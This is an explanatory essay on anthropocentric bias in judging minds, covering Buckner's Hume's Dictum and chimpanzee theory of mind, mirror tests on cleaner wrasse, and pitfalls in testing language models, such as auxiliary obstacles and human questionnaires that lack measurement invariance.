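Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing or believing, to others. Psychologists have asked since 1978 whether chimpanzees have it. Buckner's *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum* (2013) describes a dispute in which both sides accepted much the same evidence. Chimpanzees had some success in responding to what others could see when competing, but mostly failed when they had to cooperate. Supporters thought success in competition could be enough to count as theory of mind. Sceptics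 such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli reserved the term for an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. They thought the chimpanzees might only be reading behaviour, such as the direction of another animal's gaze.

Part of the disagreement is about how reliably an animal must track what others feel or see. No animal, including humans, does this perfectly, and an unreliable method can be sensible. If a low-ranking chimpanzee loses 100 units of well-being by ignoring an angry rival and 1 unit by running away from a calm one, it should run whenever the chance of anger is above about 1%. It should therefore run from a posture that means anger one time in twenty, even though 19 of every 20 flights will be false alarms.

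Buckner distinguishes three forms of anthropocentrism:

- Methodological anthropocentrism is testing animals on tasks that suit humans, without regard to the animals' own abilities and way of life.
- Evaluative anthropocentrism is considering animals intelligent or interesting only if they behave like us.
- Semantic anthropocentrism is making a vague term precise by requiring human-level ability.

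Povinelli criticised biased tasks and biased values, but Buckner argues that Povinelli's own definition of theory of mind was semantically anthropocentric. It also set a standard that people don't usually meet. Povinelli conceded that people seldom reason about mental states in this way in everyday life, and that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children". Anthropofabulation is this combination of semantic anthropocentrism and an exaggerated view of normal human performance. People easily exaggerate their performance because they invent careful reasons for things they did on a whim and remember events that never happened. Tulving's requirement that episodic memory involve reliving the past is open to the same criticism, because human memories are largely reconstructions.

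As a remedy, Buckner turns to David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that when a hypothesis explains a mental operation common to people and animals, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". Hume complained that philosophers' systems usually suppose a "subtility and refinement of thought" beyond the capacity of animals and "even of children and the common people in our own species". Buckner calls this passage Hume's Dictum. Researchers can use it to avoid asking too much of animals, just as they use Morgan's Canon to avoid crediting them with too much.

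Buckner can't assume that both people and animals have theory of mind, because that is in dispute, so he applies the Dictum to any vague term whose agreed meaning could plausibly cover both. The criteria for such a term must be fair to people and animals, and children and ordinary adults must typically be able to meet them.

Many existing comparisons are too unfair to use. The primatologist Christophe Boesch found that experimenters had compared captive chimpanzees with free-ranging humans, and had tested children with a parent nearby but apes without one. The animals' experience also matters. In 1996 Povinelli and a colleague reported that their chimpanzees failed a range of tasks testing what they understood about seeing. In 2008 another team's chimpanzees passed some of the same tasks, and the team suggested that its chimpanzees had spent more time working with people.

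The mention of children is harder to apply. Animals will almost certainly share an ability if the standard is a six-month-old baby, and almost certainly won't if it is a twenty-year-old. Buckner suggests using children too young to have had years of learning that no animal could get. This still leaves room for choice, and the Dictum can't settle whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. It does rule out denying them one for failing a standard that most people seldom meet. Sceptics who want to study the most sophisticated human reasoning can give it its own name.

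Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, finds the same bias in criticisms of neural networks, such as the complaint that they need far more examples than people do. An earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets many more examples than the one that common sense counts. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain may replay them during sleep. It is fair to count these views, but doing so doesn't always close the gap. AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life, so he would have had to replay each one 2,000 times in his head to catch up.

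### Failures that hide an ability

A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is nervous. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers allow for such obstacles when they test people but often forget them when they test language models. They call this error auxiliary oversight and describe three kinds of obstacle.

A test may require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. For example, researchers can test a model's knowledge of grammar by asking it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gave better results, because a model may be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

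The model may also have too little computation available. One experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

Finally, one process inside the model can interfere with another. Researchers trained a network to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed those answers.

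Unequal test conditions can reverse a comparison between people and models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

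A failure is harder to interpret when the obstacle is close to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did poorly. Millière and Rathkopf accept such an excuse only if the obstacle lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability. Counting probably meets this standard, but keeping track of positions is arguably part of solving such a puzzle.

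People could explain away every failure by citing auxiliary factors, just as a supporter of Macphail's hypothesis can always suggest another contextual variable. Anyone who proposes an obstacle should therefore predict what would happen without it. If counting is the problem, a model that can count by running a short program should solve the shuffled puzzles. If it still fails, counting doesn't explain the failure.

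Even success may not persuade someone who thinks only the human method counts, a view Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. A model that adds numbers by a general procedure no person uses can still add, because the procedure works for sums the model has never seen. One could object that human cognition is the right yardstick because human thought is the only undisputed example of thought that uses language, and these models learn from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to where to look, not as conditions a machine must meet. A definition that required brain tissue would exclude machines in advance, just as requiring a hippocampus for mental simulation would exclude AlphaGo.

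A machine can add whether or not it uses a child's method, but someone who wants to use it as a model of how children learn arithmetic has good reason to care which method it uses.

### Successes that prove too little

The opposite error is to credit a system with an ability because it passed a test. A program may pass just by looking up stored answers.

Training can produce the same problem in animals. Rhesus macaques normally fail the mirror test. In one experiment, macaques looked in a mirror while a painful laser shone on their faces, and researchers rewarded them over thousands of trials for touching the spot. Afterwards, the monkeys touched marks on themselves, but also marks on walls and on other monkeys. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, compares such results to the literary talent of a monkey taught to type a line of Shakespeare.

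The best protection is to test a system on new problems where the suspected shortcut would fail. Researchers can also look inside a neural network, but Millière and Rathkopf warn that a pattern found there can match a human concept and yet contribute little to what the network does. To find out whether the pattern matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

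### A chimpanzee test given to fish

Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test in 1970 with chimpanzees, but the test is only part of the evidence that they connect a reflection with their own bodies. De Waal reports that chimpanzees use his sunglasses as mirrors to inspect their teeth, so we would hardly need the test to reach that conclusion. Much of this supporting evidence is missing when researchers give the test to very different animals.

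The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) put mirrors in the tanks of ten cleaner wrasse. Most attacked their reflections at first. After a few days they stopped fighting and did odd things in front of the mirror, such as swimming upside down, possibly to check whether the reflection moved with them. Kohda's team then injected a small brown mark, resembling a parasite, under the throat skin of four fish, where they could see it only in the mirror. Three of the four scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank or on a rock, 37 times in all. None did so without a mirror, or when the mark was transparent.

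Kohda and colleagues considered three readings. The fish may have failed the test because the scraping was not directed at the self. They may have passed and be self-aware, or they may have passed without being self-aware. The team preferred the last of these. De Waal was more sceptical. The injection may have irritated the skin, and macaques that fail with a purely visual mark do use a mirror to groom around a head implant, which they can feel. The wrasse might also have mistaken their reflection for another fish with a parasite and scraped themselves in response.

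Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, varied the experiment to test these objections.

| What the fish experienced | Result |
|---|---|
| A brown mark and a familiar mirror | All 14 new fish scraped their throats |
| A blue or green mark and a familiar mirror | None of 6 scraped |
| A brown mark about 3 mm deep instead of less than 1 mm | The fish scraped equally often with and without a mirror |
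| A brown mark, and a view of another marked fish through glass | None of 6 scraped |
| A mirror at one end of the tank, then at the other | None of 6 attacked its reflection |
| A brown mark and a first encounter with a mirror | 5 of 9 scraped within two hours |

The view through glass counts against the idea that seeing any fish with a parasite sets off scraping. Irritation alone probably doesn't explain the scraping either, because a blue mark should itch as much as a brown one. The fish might still need to feel something, as well as see a mark that looks like a parasite, before it scrapes.

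A failed mark test can easily mislead. If Kohda's team had used only blue and green marks, they would have concluded that the species can't recognise itself. Only about 40% of the 97 chimpanzees tested have passed, and some of the rest may not care about a spot of paint. A more interesting mark doesn't always help, though, since marmosets with a dot of chocolate cream on their heads tried to eat it off the mirror.

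The fish that had never seen a mirror are the hardest to interpret. Gallup and James Anderson had proposed that such animals should not pass immediately, because they need time to learn what a reflection is. Kohda and colleagues expected sceptics to use the five fish that passed quickly against them. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, and six of nine fish scraped within two hours. This time the researchers took the speed as evidence that the fish had a sense of self before they saw the mirror. So quick success can count for or against self-recognition, depending on whose standard is used. The question can't be settled from the original work with chimpanzees, because Gallup watched only two animals new to mirrors, for 30 minutes.

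The laboratory's view of the fish has changed as well. In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) conclude that wrasse have "private self-awareness". They rely on experiments with photographs, reported earlier in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*. Fish with experience of mirrors attacked a stranger's photograph but not their own. When the team combined one fish's face with another's body, the fish responded to the face. The fish also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark, but not after seeing a stranger with one.

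This is better evidence of self-recognition than the mirror test, because a photograph doesn't move with the fish. But the review defines private self-awareness as awareness of one's inner life, such as emotions and goals, and a fish could remember its own face without being aware of its emotions. All these wrasse experiments come from the same laboratory in Osaka, and Gallup and Anderson reasonably ask for positive results from several laboratories.

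Gallup thought that an animal that recognises itself could also understand other minds and reflect on death. Kohda's team points out that this doesn't hold even for people. Children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they pass the Sally-Anne test, and some people with brain injuries can no longer recognise themselves in a mirror, though their theory of mind is intact.

A label for a species can also rest on very few individuals. Reiss (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, reports on four whales at the New York Aquarium. Two examined themselves at the mirror, and one of those two passed a single mark test in a series. If the result is sound, at least one beluga can recognise itself, but the result is a poor guide to what another beluga will do.

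### Human questionnaires given to machines

Psychologists usually word some questionnaire items in reverse. A questionnaire about sociability might include "I enjoy parties" and "I prefer to be alone", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which people's scores on the two kinds of item correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. Language models' scores correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, because the models tended to agree with both kinds or disagree with both. Such response habits accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16% in people's.

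The usual scoring can hide a tendency to agree. Suppose answers run from 1 to 5, and the psychologist reverses the second item by subtracting the answer from 6. A person of average sociability answers 3 to both items and scores 3 on each. A model that answers 4 to both, only because it tends to agree with everything, scores 4 and 2, which also averages 3.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't read such scores as human traits without first testing for measurement invariance, which means that the questions work in the same way in both groups. A common model of the answer to question $i$ is

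$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the trait, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on it, $\tau_i$ is the starting level, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Suppose $\lambda_i$ is 0.5 for everyone, but $\tau_i$ is 1 for people and 2 for language models. A person and a model that both have a trait level of 4 would then give average answers of 3 and 4. The model would look more sociable only because the question works differently for it.

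Some researchers think that strict invariance is too demanding. *GYROval* mentions a widely used index of human values that lacks it even across countries. An alternative is to check scores against something outside the questionnaire, such as how a model behaves in conversation. This seems sufficient for predicting that behaviour, but a claim that a model is more sociable than the average person still needs some evidence that the questions mean the same for both.

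*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that psychologists validate a test on a sample of people who represent those it is for. Asking one language model the same questions a thousand times does not provide such a sample, because all the answers come from one subject.

Most of these problems concern questionnaires about attitudes and personality. A model can't do well on a mathematics test by agreeing with everything, though it may have seen the questions before.

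### Factors and thresholds

It is circular to say that a language model did well on a set of tests because it ranks high on a general factor calculated from those test scores. People are tempted to make this mistake once a capacity has a name and a number. Thomson showed that such a factor can appear without any single ability behind it.

A factor found in questionnaire answers isn't always a trait. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), language models' answers can fall into groups that reflect only whether the items were worded forwards or in reverse. Naming these factors "warmth" and "reserve" would mistake the wording of the questionnaire for traits of the model. The paper adds that a poor fit doesn't prove that the language model lacks the trait, because the method may be unsuitable.

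A threshold such as "human-level" misleads in a different way, because it sounds like a natural boundary, such as the freezing point of water. Many properties of water change together at 0°C, so knowing that a sample is below that temperature tells us a good deal about it. But a program that moves from the 49th to the 51st percentile of human scores may hardly change. The line also moves with the age, schooling and culture of the people whose scores set it. Whether a model that reasons before answering reaches the line also depends on how much computing the tester allows, since the same model can fail a problem with a short chain of reasoning and solve it with a longer one.

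De Waal objects to the pass mark in the mirror test for a similar reason. Robins fail it, and some repeatedly attack their reflections in windows. Capuchin monkeys also fail, but females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflections as with an unfamiliar monkey. They don't seem to recognise themselves, but they don't treat the reflection as a stranger either. Classing both species as lacking self-awareness hides this difference. Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, criticises the broader habit of setting humans against "animals", as if all other species were alike.

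### Better categories or none

Despite these errors, Buckner argues against dropping the labels and simply reporting what each system did, because that would amount to giving up comparative psychology. Humans, chimpanzees and ravens would each have a separate psychology, and nobody could say which abilities they share. He recommends adding finer distinctions to broad terms, as chemists distinguish isotopes of an element without asking which is the genuine one. A researcher could then speak of basic, typical and exceptional forms of theory of mind.

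The reply is persuasive because people need to know about cases that nobody has tested. Even the description "scrapes its throat when it sees a brown mark in a mirror" groups different fish and different occasions, and anyone who expects the next wrasse to do the same is relying on that category. However, this doesn't justify every broad label. If "self-aware" adds nothing to what we can predict from "recognises its own face", we should use the narrower label.

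### What a careful user reports

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats a test score as a provisional profile under defined conditions, to be checked for changes when the tester rewords the questions or changes the tools. The same caution is appropriate for animals. The table shows how it applies to the wrasse and to an imaginary language model that solves letter puzzles.

| What to report | Cleaner wrasse | Language model |
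|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Using a mirror to find a mark on its own body | Finding the rule in a letter puzzle and applying it to new letters |
| Conditions of testing | A brown mark under the throat, and about a week with a large mirror | Three worked examples, a program for counting, and a fixed limit on reasoning |
| Population in which the test was validated | Chimpanzees, with controls later added for wrasse from one laboratory | People, with no validation yet for language models |
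| Predictions licensed | It will scrape at other parasite-like marks that it can see only in a mirror | It will solve similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet |
| What would withdraw the label | Other laboratories find that marked strangers cause just as much scraping | It fails the shuffled puzzles even though it counts the positions correctly |

Neither column supports a claim about self-awareness or general intelligence. The report on the language model also needs a version number and a date, because an update can change a model's behaviour overnight, while a wrasse caught next year will probably behave much like one caught last year.
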